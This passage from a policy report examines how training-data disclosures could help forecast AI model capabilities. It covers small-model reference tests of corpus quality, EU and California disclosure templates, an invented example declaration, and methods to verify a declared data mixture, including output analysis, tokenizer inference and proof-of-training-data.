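The best evidence that this could work comes from Magnusson and colleagues, most of them at Ai2. They trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, using 14 model sizes from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters and three random starting points for each. The corpora included C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, and versions with code removed or with stricter filters. For each of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, they checked whether the one that produced better small models also produced better 1-billion-parameter models, judged by the average of ten benchmarks. Comparisons between 150-million-parameter models identified the better corpus about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although each of these models took only about 2% of the large model's compute.

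Forecasters usually fit curves to results from several small model sizes. For the same compute, none of the eight versions of this method that were tested chose between corpora better than a ranking at a single size. A standard test therefore needs only one model size. But a ranking at one size cannot show whether a corpus that does worse in small runs would do better in large ones.

How well small models predict the better corpus depends heavily on the score used. Small models solve almost no programming problems, so their accuracy on HumanEval hardly differs between corpora. Comparing the probability they gave to the correct answer instead predicted the better corpus for coding about 80% of the time. The same change did not help with two mathematics benchmarks, where the predictions stayed close to guessing. Scores also vary randomly between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points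 for some corpora even at 1 billion parameters, so the test should include several runs.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that the best learning rate (how far the training software moves the parameters at each step) differs between corpora. At one common rate, DCLM's data beat a more strictly deduplicated version of the same data, but at a slightly higher rate the order reversed. A developer would tune the rate for its own data in a large run, so a test that uses one recipe for every corpus can favour the wrong one.

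Their remedy is a learning rate between a hundredth and a tenth of the usual one. With such small steps, the result depends mainly on how closely the training text resembles the test text. They ranked 23 corpora using small models and compared the results with rankings from larger models tuned separately for each corpus. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at the usual rates and above 0.92 at low ones. The largest model had 1 billion parameters, as in *DataDecide*, so neither study shows that the rankings hold for frontier models.

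A model trained at such a low rate learns much less than usual, so its score should not be plotted on an ordinary compute curve. The score's rank among those of public corpora is still informative, and a forecaster can look up the multipliers of the corpora ranked just above and below it.

The sample also needs to preserve repetition, so the developer should choose documents at random and include every repetition of each. If the developer instead drew passages at random from the whole training sequence, a document that the large model read 16 times would usually appear in the sample only once. Wang and colleagues tested only single passes through the data and describe repeated text as an open problem, so this part of the method would need separate testing.

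One run takes about 1.4×10^19 FLOP, or roughly ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU at 40% of its peak speed. At the much slower average pace implied by *DataDecide*'s total of 820,000 GPU-hours, it would still take less than a week. Access is a bigger obstacle than compute, because someone outside the data team has to either handle 15 billion tokens of a company's most valuable text or trust the company to run the test itself.

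### What existing forms require

In the EU, every developer of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's fields. For text, the developer picks one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000. The developer also describes the types of content and the languages, and reports on six kinds of source: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, text it crawled from the web, user data, synthetic data and other sources.

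Some of these fields would help a forecaster. Developers must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for a given type of content, which could help the forecaster identify the closest public corpus. They must list the web domains that supplied the most text, up to the top 10% of those they crawled. They must also name any AI model on the market that they used to generate training data. But they need not report models that only "clean or enrich data", and it is unclear whether that exempts models that rephrase web pages.

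The training data summary omits, by design, the facts with the most predictive value. The European Commission states that developers need not disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources". The section on data processing covers copyright and the removal of illegal content, but explicitly excludes selection meant to make a model more capable. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary exists to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and the Commission weighed this purpose against the protection of trade secrets.

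Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice use its *Model Documentation Form* to record the number of parameters, the training compute and the size of the training data, each to at least two significant figures. They also describe in a few hundred words how they obtained, selected and processed the data. According to a copy of the code's *Transparency Chapter* hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the EU's AI Office sees these details only if it requests them and gives a legal basis, and it must keep them confidential.

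The AI Office could use these figures to calculate the average number of passes a dense model made over its dataset. Dividing the compute by six times the number of parameters gives the number of tokens processed in training, and dividing that by the size of the dataset gives the number of passes. This doesn't work for mixture-of-experts models, because the calculation needs the number of active parameters and the form has a field only for total parameters.

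California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. They must list the sources or owners of the datasets, the number (a general range is enough) and types of data points, and the dates of collection and first use. They must also state whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, whether they bought or licensed any of the data, whether they cleaned the data and why, and whether they used synthetic data.

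| Fact | EU public template | Model Documentation Form | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | Three broad ranges | Two significant figures | General ranges allowed |
| Parameters and training compute | No | Yes | No |
| Domain and language shares | Description only | Description only | Types of data only |
| Synthetic share | Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes or no |
| Generator | Name or description | Description | No |
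| Fraction of the pool kept | No | No | No |
| Mixture of the last phase | No | No | No |
| Separate figure for curation and generation compute | No | No | No |
| Closest public corpus | Names of large public datasets | No | Sources or owners of datasets |
| Reference test | No | No | No |

### A completed declaration

Suppose a developer submits the following declaration for an invented model called Heron.

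| Item | Declared value |
|---|---|
| Model | Dense, 100 billion parameters |
| Tokens read in training | 10 trillion |
| Training compute | 6.0×10^24 FLOP |
| Main phase (9.5 trillion tokens) | 70% web, 18% code, 4% mathematics, 8% books and papers |
| Last phase (0.5 trillion tokens) | 30% web, 30% code, 30% mathematics, 10% books and papers |
| Language | 90% of the prose is English |
| Synthetic text | 2 trillion tokens of web pages rephrased by Llama 3.1 8B, read once |
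| Natural web text | 2.4 trillion distinct tokens (2.4% of the extracted pool), read twice on average |
| Compute for curation and generation | 6.5×10^22 FLOP |
| Closest public corpus | DCLM-Baseline |
| Reference test | Above DCLM-Baseline and below Apple's benchmark-targeted selection in all three runs |

A regulator can first check that the figures agree. The two phases contain 6.8 trillion tokens of web text. Subtracting the 2 trillion synthetic tokens leaves 4.8 trillion, which is two passes through 2.4 trillion. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 6.4×10^22 FLOP to read 2 trillion tokens and write another 2 trillion, which is close to the declared figure.

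The next step is to choose a baseline. DCLM-RefinedWeb, the corpus before DCLM's quality classifier filters it, is convenient because Apple's experiments measured multipliers against it. The regulator's curve should come from models trained on that corpus at 100 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Heron, so that over-training affects Heron and the baseline models equally.

On Apple's ten general benchmarks, DCLM's classifier improved results as much as using about 2.6 times the compute would, and the benchmark-targeted selection as much as 4.7 times. Heron's data ranked between the two, which suggests a multiplier between 2.6 and 4.7 in small runs. Rankings from small models can be wrong, but this one is plausible because Heron's developer filtered about as strictly as DCLM did and added rephrased pages, which have usually helped, and because training on the natural text twice should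 do little harm.

Heron used 1,000 times as much compute as the largest runs behind Apple's curves, so the regulator has to allow for the multiplier changing with scale. If the baseline's loss falls with an exponent of 0.050 and Heron's exponent is between 0.048 and 0.052, a difference that small runs could easily miss, the multiplier could shrink by as much as 24% or grow by as much as 32%. That widens its range to 2.0–6.2. Heron's effective compute on general tests would then be between 1.2×10^25 and 3.7×10^25 FLOP, relative to DCLM-RefinedWeb.

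If the baseline curve predicted a score of 50% on MMLU-Pro for 6.0×10^24 FLOP, the slope of 0.79 used earlier would turn this range into a forecast of 56% to 65%. The range accounts only for the effect of the data, so an unusual architecture or heavy post-training could put Heron outside it. The regulator should also raise the upper end if the generator was one of the strongest models available, because a test model with 150 million parameters could absorb only a little of the knowledge stored in such a generator.

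This range does not apply to coding, because a model trained on DCLM-RefinedWeb, a web corpus, would give no useful baseline. Heron's overall share of code is 18.6%, so the regulator should use a curve from models with a similar share and expect a somewhat better result because of the extra code in the last phase. The end of Heron's training included 150 billion tokens of mathematics, which probably raised its mathematics scores, but the reference test is too small to show by how much.

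## Why are data descriptors hard to standardize?

Two developers with identical training data could fill in Heron's declaration differently. One could truthfully report that 10% of its data is mathematics and the other that none is, because there is no agreed rule for what counts as mathematics or when to count it. Quality is even harder to report, because it depends on what the model is for. The EU has required a standard summary of training data since August 2025, but the largest developers have mostly given broad ranges and general descriptions. A forecaster could still learn from a rough common scheme which subjects were in the data, but not how useful the text on them was.

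### One page, several categories

Suppose a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains 8 trillion from web pages, 1.5 trillion from code repositories and 0.5 trillion from books and papers. One trillion of the web tokens are mathematics, such as lecture notes and answers on homework forums, but the developer has no separate mathematics collection. Mathematics is then 0% of the corpus if tokens are classified by source and 10% if they are classified by content.

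Now suppose the developer has a model rewrite 2 trillion tokens of the web text at the same length, including half of the mathematics. A rewritten page about algebra is web text by origin, mathematics by subject and synthetic by authorship. If each page can go in only one category, the shares depend on whether origin, subject or authorship takes priority.

| Rule for sorting (illustration) | Web | Code | Mathematics | Books and papers | Synthetic |
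|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By source | 80% | 15% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| By content | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Synthetic first, then by source | 60% | 15% | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Synthetic first, then by content | 55% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 20% |

Under the European Commission's template, developers should list a dataset that fits several categories only under the most relevant one, with an exception for synthetic data. Synthetic text that a developer generates or commissions goes in the synthetic section, but a synthetic dataset that anyone can download goes under public datasets. A developer who downloads FinePhrase, the synthetic dataset mentioned earlier, would therefore list it as public data, while one who produced the same text in-house would list it as synthetic, or might leave it out, arguing that the model only cleaned existing pages.

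A grid with a row for each source and a column for each subject would avoid the forced choice, and each cell could give the share that is model-written. But a developer can fill in the columns only after labelling every page by subject, and there are several ways to do that.

### Two maps of the same web

Large web corpora such as FineWeb and the DCLM corpus come without a summary of their contents. To provide one, *Organize the Web* labels each page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. The scheme puts mathematics under science and technology instead of making it a separate topic, so a developer who used it could not fill in Heron's mathematics line.

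*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes a corpus of 23.6 billion web pages with labels in 12 categories. Its subject labels work like a library's decimal system, in which 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. A page can have a second label in each category, which helps when it fits more than one, but means that the labels' shares of the corpus can add up to more than 100%. Essential AI borrowed one of its lists of page types from *Organize the Web*, so the two schemes partly overlap.

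A developer could reasonably use the term "web mathematics" for collections that differ widely in size and content. By Essential AI's subject label, mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of the pages in its corpus of about 24 trillion tokens. Other teams have built collections of mathematical web text with 12 billion, 120 billion and 264 billion tokens, which would be 0.05%, 0.5% and 1.1% of a 24-trillion-token corpus. These teams used different extraction methods and quality standards, so their token counts do not measure the same thing.

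Labelling errors distort the reported shares of rare subjects most. Both projects relied on a small classifier to label their pages. Suppose 0.5% of pages are about mathematics, and a classifier finds all of them but also mislabels 1% of the other pages as mathematics. The reported share would be about 1.5%, three times the true figure. The same problem would affect the figure for virology or any other small subject that worries a regulator.

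### What to count, and when

A source's share of a dataset also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. The pages in Essential AI's corpus average about 1,000 tokens. If a developer added 24 million books of 100,000 tokens each, books would make up 0.1% of the documents but 9% of the tokens.

Even the amount of text in a token varies, because each developer's tokenizer splits text differently. A tokenizer built mainly for English often needs more tokens for the same passage in another language, which inflates that language's share of the token count. Counting bytes would remove the dependence on the tokenizer, but some scripts use two or three bytes per letter where English uses one.

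Repetition creates a larger gap between a dataset's share of the stored text and its share of what the model reads. Suppose a model reads a mathematics collection of 100 billion tokens ten times and 9 trillion tokens of other text once. Mathematics is 1.1% of the stored text but 10% of what the model reads. Under the Commission's template, developers report the size of the data after processing and before training, which is the stored amount. They can also omit continually changing datasets from the estimate.

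The reported share also depends on which part of the run it covers. Heron's declaration implies that mathematics was 4% of the main phase, 30% of the last phase and 5.3% of the whole run. Some developers have no clear phases because they adjust the mixture gradually or several times. A standard could instead require the shares for each tenth of the run, but Heron's last tenth would combine the end of the main phase with all of the last phase and show 17% mathematics. A forecaster could not tell from this that the final 500 billion tokens were 30% mathematics.

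Separate tables of topic and format shares can also mislead when the effects of topic and format interact. *Organize the Web* trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on nine tests. A better mixture of topics raised the average by 2.1 points, and a better mixture of formats raised it by 1.8. Using both raised it by 3.0 points, less than the 3.9 expected from adding the two gains. On HellaSwag, the topic mixture alone lowered the score from 57.5% to 56.2%, but combining it with the format mixture raised the score to 60.1%. Adding the separate effects would have given the wrong prediction in both cases, although small differences between single runs may be noise.

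### Quality has no scale of its own

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares data disclosure rules to nutrition labels and argues that both need to draw on research into what makes disclosure effective. The comparison is weakest for quality, because a page that is good for one purpose may be poor for another, while a gram of sugar is the same in every food. Changing the target tests for Apple's benchmark-targeted filter changed which pages it kept, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* calls quality "inherently task-dependent".

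The mixtures in *Organize the Web* show the same dependence at the level of subjects. The mixture chosen for MMLU strongly favoured science and technology, followed by history and health, and gave more weight to academic writing. The one chosen for HellaSwag favoured hobbies, fashion and tutorials. A bread recipe counts as a tutorial in this scheme, so it would be much more useful in the HellaSwag mixture than in the MMLU one.

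A classifier's score depends on the training examples its makers chose. DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers learned from different examples, so neither score can be converted into the other. The percentage of data a developer kept is also hard to compare across pools, because the top 10% of a good pool is better than the top 10% of a poor one.

Essential AI labels several properties separately instead of giving one score, including depth of reasoning, level of education, technical correctness and errors left by the extractor. This is more informative, but a forecaster still has to decide how much each property matters for a given test. The common scoring program suggested earlier would make scores comparable, but regulators would then have to choose which kind of text counts as good. In the QualityPajama experiments, the ranking of filtered datasets changed considerably with the test text.

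### Labels with legal consequences

If the rules allow several correct answers, a developer can report a smaller figure without lying. Suppose a regulator required extra safety tests for any model with more than 5% mathematics in its training data. The developer of the invented 10-trillion-token corpus could classify the data by source and report 0%. If the rule concerned synthetic text, the developer could describe the rewriting as cleaning. Developers would probably also change the data themselves where that was easy, for example by keeping the amount of a regulated category just below the threshold.

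The Commission's template addresses one version of this problem by telling developers not to split a public dataset when checking whether it exceeds the 3% threshold for naming it. A developer that breaks the rules on summaries risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the threat of a fine does not affect which of two permitted definitions a developer chooses.

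### What developers have published in the EU

The AI Office, which oversees these rules, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and few developers complied before then. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found only five summaries. Four came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. The fifth, about Microsoft's Phi-4, resembled the template but did not call itself a public summary. The search found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* notes that OpenAI and Google had instead put very brief descriptions of their data in the documents accompanying their models.

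Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on up to 242 criteria, giving more weight to important ones. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness covers whether readers can easily access and understand it. The table gives the transparency scores for each section and both overall scores as percentages.

| Section | SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | Bielik (SpeakLeash) | Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) |
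|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 69 | 87 | 89 | 87 | 70 |
| General information | 74 | 75 | 87 | 71 | 70 |
| Public datasets | 96 | 100 | 87 | 4 | 100 |
| Private datasets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 54 | 100 |
| Crawled data | 100 | 100 | 84 | 0 | 100 |
| User data | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Synthetic and other data | 60 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 100 |
| Data processing | 92 | 100 | 99 | 52 | 100 |
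| Overall transparency | 83 | 93 | 88 | 33 | 87 |
| Overall usefulness | 86 | 97 | 71 | 25 | 95 |

These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, so a forecaster may learn little from a high score. Bria AI did well partly because it used only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. A developer can get full marks without disclosing what share of its training data comes from any domain.

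The answers also came in different forms. Hugging Face put the names of the models that generated its synthetic data in the wrong field. Microsoft replied that it follows the laws on personal information when asked whether it had used public data. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the template produced documents too varied to compare easily, and they recommend more structured questions instead of prose.

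Many more summaries appeared once enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind the January search, counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, 64 of which had been graded. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. Pleias, a French developer of open models, received an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. The graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta received a C+ or C for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness.

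OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is typical of what a forecaster gets from a large developer. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists web content, reference works, technical documentation and source code without giving their shares. For languages, it reports "strong English coverage". It names Common Crawl but not which of its periodic snapshots OpenAI used. To a yes-or-no question about licensed data, OpenAI added a third box marked "Other". For synthetic data, the summary names GPT-5, OpenAI's o-series models and the GPT-4 family, and also mentions specialised models from OpenAI and third parties.

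The template also requires a list of the top 10% of crawled websites, which could be very long. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* reports that FineWeb draws on 4 million websites, so its list would have 400,000 entries, though the 10,000 largest websites account for 28% of the pages. OpenAI listed only types of websites, such as patent repositories and government resources.

Maynard compared 11 summaries in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and found that the text was in the top size range in six and the middle one in five. The top range includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5, but also SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters. Google answered three of the six questions about sources, and Maynard treats the missing answers as unknown rather than as "no".

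Part of the vagueness comes from the AI Office's template. Open Future, a European policy organisation, had proposed that developers report the precise size and composition of their datasets. According to its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the AI Office kept Open Future's categories of sources but replaced the precise figures with broad ranges. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that rules on the composition of datasets also leave hidden the practices and standards that shape those datasets.

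The summaries may improve under pressure. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California law requires only a high-level summary, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had avoided giving details of individual datasets in theirs, apparently to protect trade secrets.

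### What existing standards leave open

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a widely used proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions for a dataset's makers about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who will maintain it. The questions specify which topics a description should cover, but the answers are in prose, so two developers can describe the same contents with different categories. Each datasheet also covers only one dataset, while a training run may sample from dozens at different rates.

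Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, makes dataset descriptions readable by software. It records a dataset's version, licence, files and data fields. If developers described their public datasets in Croissant, a forecaster would know which copy of Common Crawl they had used. A Croissant file can record that a page is labelled "mathematics", but the format does not define which pages should get that label.

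ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. It provides a shared vocabulary, ways to measure properties such as accuracy, completeness and consistency, and a process for managing them. Because quality depends on the task, each organisation chooses its own measures and targets, so two developers can both follow the standard and report figures that a forecaster cannot compare. Some of the measures, such as completeness, also fit a table of customer records better than a web crawl, because nobody can say what a complete crawl would contain.

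None of the three provides a common list of domains for training text, a rule for counting repeated tokens, or a reference classifier for quality. A standard can also be too uniform. Hugging Face warns that a single format for every kind of training data would obscure the details that matter most for each.

### Would a rough scheme be good enough?

Forecasters may not need precise categories. Including coarse facts about data and architecture reduced the error of Liu and colleagues' forecasts for 92 open models by 3% to 28%, even though the models' developers had never agreed on definitions. Shared definitions should work at least as well, unless developers start choosing their labels to suit the rules.

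*Organize the Web* partly tests how much a better scheme could add. It uses 48 carefully defined categories of topic and format, far more than any existing form includes. The shares of these categories account for most of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's filter but considerably less of the benefit of DCLM's.

Essential AI's experiments allow a stricter test with a single label. The company trained a 2.3-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens of general web text from DCLM-Baseline, then finished training each version on 80 billion tokens from one of several collections. Every version therefore used the same compute, about 5.5×10^21 FLOP. The table gives percentage scores on two mathematics tests.

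| Text used for the last 80 billion tokens | Size of the collection, in tokens | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline (general web text) | 3.6 trillion | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| MegaMath Web, top 10% | 30 billion | 9.8 | 7.9 |
| OpenWebMath | 12 billion | 14.6 | 9.3 |
| Essential AI's top mathematics pages | 29 billion | 21.3 | 11.0 |
| Essential AI's mathematics pages, chosen with FineMath's classifier | 34 billion | 22.4 | 11.5 |
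| FineMath 3+ | 32 billion | 26.4 | 11.7 |

A developer could describe each of the last five runs as 80% general web text and 20% mathematics. Without that description, a forecaster would have to allow for any GSM8K score from 4.8% to 26.4%. Knowing that the last phase was mathematics narrows the range only to 9.8%–26.4%, about three-quarters of its original width. On MATH, the same information cuts the range roughly in half. The name of the collection would narrow the forecast much further, but a developer with a private collection has no such name to give.

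Having every developer use the same labelling program would probably improve the forecast more than having regulators write longer definitions. Essential AI's classifier has 0.5 billion parameters and took about 90,000 GPU-hours to label 23.6 billion pages. At that rate, labelling the 15-billion-token sample from the reference test would take fewer than 60 GPU-hours. The sample has about 15 million pages, so chance would have very little effect on the measured share of even a category that makes up 0.5% of the data. The program would still mislabel some pages, and its error rate could differ between ordinary and rewritten text, but developers could no longer choose the definition of mathematics that suited them.

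## Can a declared data mixture be checked?

A declared data mixture can be checked only roughly unless the developer opens its records. An outsider can estimate the share of web pages or code in the training text from a model's output alone, if the model hasn't yet been trained to chat. In a 2026 test on OLMo 3, such an estimate came within 2 percentage points of the true share of web text, but it put books at 3% instead of 13%. To confirm more, a verifier needs the training data and copies of the model saved during the run. Even then, the verifier can miss small additions to the data and can't tell from the text alone which pages a language model rewrote.

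| What the verifier can examine | What this can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a base model | Approximate shares of a few broad domains | Quality, repetition, synthetic share, small collections |
| Tokenizer | Shares of languages and code in the tokenizer's own training text | The model's training text, unless the two match |
| Training data, code and saved copies of the model | Nearly all the text the model read, and so its domains, repetition and named corpora | Small undeclared additions, and which pages a model rewrote |

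### Estimating the mixture from what a model writes

A language model learns to imitate its training text, so the kinds of text it writes without a prompt should reflect the kinds it was trained on. Liu and colleagues used this to fill gaps in the data behind their forecasts for 92 open models. They gave each model only the marker that begins a document, then sampled each token from the model's probabilities. One model wrote a forum thread about getting a dog, and another wrote a patent for treating power-station waste.

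The team collected 5,000 to 10,000 texts per model and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sort them. It first discarded incoherent texts, then checked whether each remaining text contained code, then whether it looked like web content, then whether it was academic, and so on. A web tutorial with a few lines of Python therefore counts as code. On 258 documents from real corpora, its labels matched a human's 86% of the time.

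To test the method, the team took models trained on three public corpora and compared each domain's share of their output with its share of the corpora. The correlation was 0.916 for web text, 0.83 for reference works, 0.82 for academic text, 0.68 for code and only 0.37 for books. Models trained on more web text therefore also generate more of it, but the estimated shares could still be wrong, because estimates that were always half the true share would correlate perfectly. Three corpora are also very few to test on.

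Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, tested the shares themselves and added a correction for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of web pages as web text, but also 35% of books. If it labels 80% of a model's output as web text, the true share is 75%, because 0.95 × 75% + 0.35 × 25% = 80%. With more domains, the method looks for the shares π that minimise

‖Cᵀπ − p‖²

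Here p is the list of shares that the classifier outputs, and C is a table of how often the classifier assigns text from each domain to every other domain. The shares in π must be positive and add up to 100%.

The team fixed every setting on earlier models before trying the method on OLMo 3.

| Domain | True share of OLMo 3's data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| GitHub code | 7.1% | 12.4% |
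| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.3% |
| Books | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Scientific papers | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The estimated mixture for OLMo 3 overlaps with the true one by 86.4%. Assuming, without any test, that OLMo 3 had the same mixture as the first OLMo model would have given a higher overlap of 87.6%. The method did better on Meta's first LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, with an overlap of 95%. The overlap fell with finer categories, to between 62% and 66% for 17 domains and to 30% for 87 programming languages.

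The method cannot detect filtering. When the team estimated C4 and Common Crawl as separate sources, the overlap for the same LLaMA model fell from 95% to 42%, because C4 is a filtered part of Common Crawl and the classifier could not tell them apart. The classifier would probably also do poorly on well-rewritten pages, since it classifies text by style and not by who wrote it.

Estimates of a data mixture are also too imprecise to detect small collections. Luo and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 in which toxic text made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data, and estimated its share at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. Errors of 2 to 3 percentage points are acceptable for a large domain, but 5 billion tokens on virology would be only 0.05% of a 10-trillion-token run, which is far smaller than the error.

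These tests used base models, but the models people use have been trained further to chat or to reason through problems. Such a model may write conversations or worked solutions whatever its original corpus contained. Liu and colleagues excluded these models, and Luo and colleagues warn that the extra training may distort their estimates. Changing what a model writes can make the method less accurate. For the first OLMo model, the overlap was 94% with neutral prompts but 23% with prompts about code. The newest model in the tests is OLMo 3, and the largest, with 65 billion parameters, dates from 2023, so the method's accuracy on a current frontier model is unknown.

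*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* describes a related method that combines a model's output with a data mixing law. An outsider would rarely have such a law for a closed model.

### Testing for a particular corpus

If a declaration names a corpus, a verifier could use membership inference to test whether the model has read documents from it. These tests usually check whether the model predicts a document better than expected for text it had not seen. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which many such tests did little better than guessing when the developer had removed duplicates from the training data. Adding up the results for many documents does not reliably recover the mixture either. When Luo and colleagues tried this on four general-purpose models, the overlap between the estimated and true mixtures never reached 50%.

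Two newer methods do not yet solve the problem for a large language model's main training run. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) estimates what fraction of a given dataset a developer used, but it was tested on image generators. *WARP* (2026) needs only a model's parameters, but it recovers the mixture of domains used for fine-tuning.

### What the tokenizer reveals

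Companies often publish the tokenizer even for a closed model, so that customers can estimate their costs. Hayase and colleagues worked out what can be inferred from a tokenizer about the text used to build it. Most developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text, and joins them into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times and keeps the joins in order. The 52nd join in GPT-4o's list is a semicolon followed by a line break, which suggests that the sample contained a lot of code.

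Each join limits what the mixture could have been. Suppose that "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times per thousand characters in English and 5 times in code, while a double space occurs 5 times in English and 40 times in code. If the tokenizer joined the double space first, it must have been the more common pair overall, which requires at least 42% code. Other joins set upper limits. In general, if α_i is the share of category i and c_i,m is how often the joined pair m occurs in a sample of that category, then

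Σ α_i c_i,m ≥ Σ α_i c_i,p

for every other pair p available at that step. The verifier's samples differ from the developer's text, so some of these conditions conflict. The method finds the shares that violate them least in total.

The method's typical error on tokenizers that the team built from known mixtures was about 0.02 percentage points for five languages and 1.3 points for five domains of mostly English text. Using samples from a different source raised the error for ten languages from about 0.02 to 1.7 points. For commercial tokenizers, the method estimated that code made up 63% of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that text in languages other than English made up 39% for GPT-4o's.

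However, these are shares of the tokenizer's training text, and the model may have been trained on different text. Meta reported that 82% of the data for its first LLaMA model came from Common Crawl and C4, and 4.5% from books. The method estimated 11% web text and 23% books for the tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on different text, although *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as trained on the model's own data. If that listing is correct, the estimate is badly wrong. Either way, a regulator could not have used the estimate to check Meta's figures.

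Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer begins with 100,000 joins copied from GPT-3.5's, and OLMo and Pythia both took theirs from an earlier model. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes a tokenizer for Indian scripts that adds new joins to the end of a list taken from OpenAI, so the list reflects more than one training history.

Even a tokenizer made for the model gives only what *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) calls a coarse-grained estimate of the mix of languages, domains or sources in the training data. It cannot show how many times the model was trained on a document or what data the developer saved for the last phase of training. A surprising estimate is therefore a reason to ask the developer about the mixture, but it is too weak to prove a declaration false.

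### Proof-of-training-data

A regulator with legal powers could ask to see the data. It would then need to know that these were the data the developer really used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a procedure for establishing this proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the verifier the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during the run. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier uses three cheaper tests:

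1. The developer computes a hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. The hash determines the model's random starting parameters and the order in which it reads the documents. A developer who later swaps in a different dataset would get a different order, which would not match the checkpoints.
2. The verifier checks each checkpoint for signs of recent reading. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage peaks at the next checkpoint. A sample of 1% of the text is enough.
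3. The verifier repeats a few segments of the run and checks that each one ends close to the developer's next checkpoint.

The first two tests take about 1.3% of the compute of the original run, and the third takes more for each segment the verifier repeats. Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and examined the second test on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The second test could detect that a model had skipped as little as 5% of the declared text in a segment. It could not detect added text, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. The third test, which repeats the segment, did detect added text, even when it was only 5% extra from GitHub.

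Smaller additions can still go undetected, and the team presents its tests as a starting point and does not prove that they are secure. The tests also do not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own training material. They still work if a developer changes plans during the run, as Marin did, because the developer can compute a new hash for each new dataset.

Once a verifier knows the data are genuine, it no longer has to rely on the developer's categories. It can run a common labelling program, count how often each document appears, and look for the corpora the developer named. It can also draw its own sample for the reference test, which gives some evidence of quality. The developer doesn't have to hand over the whole dataset for these checks. With a hash tree, which combines the fingerprints of individual documents into one, it can show only the documents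 the verifier picks and prove that they belong to the declared dataset.

### Data under an international agreement

A state is unlikely to show its training data to a rival on these terms. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a way to check the data confidentially. A state's developers would declare their model weights, training code, training data and the data from the model's use. They would not have to state each domain's share of the data, because the verifier would test the data directly. The tests would run on chips with built-in security features or in a small computing cluster that both sides have secured, and would output only a brief result, such as a pass or fail.

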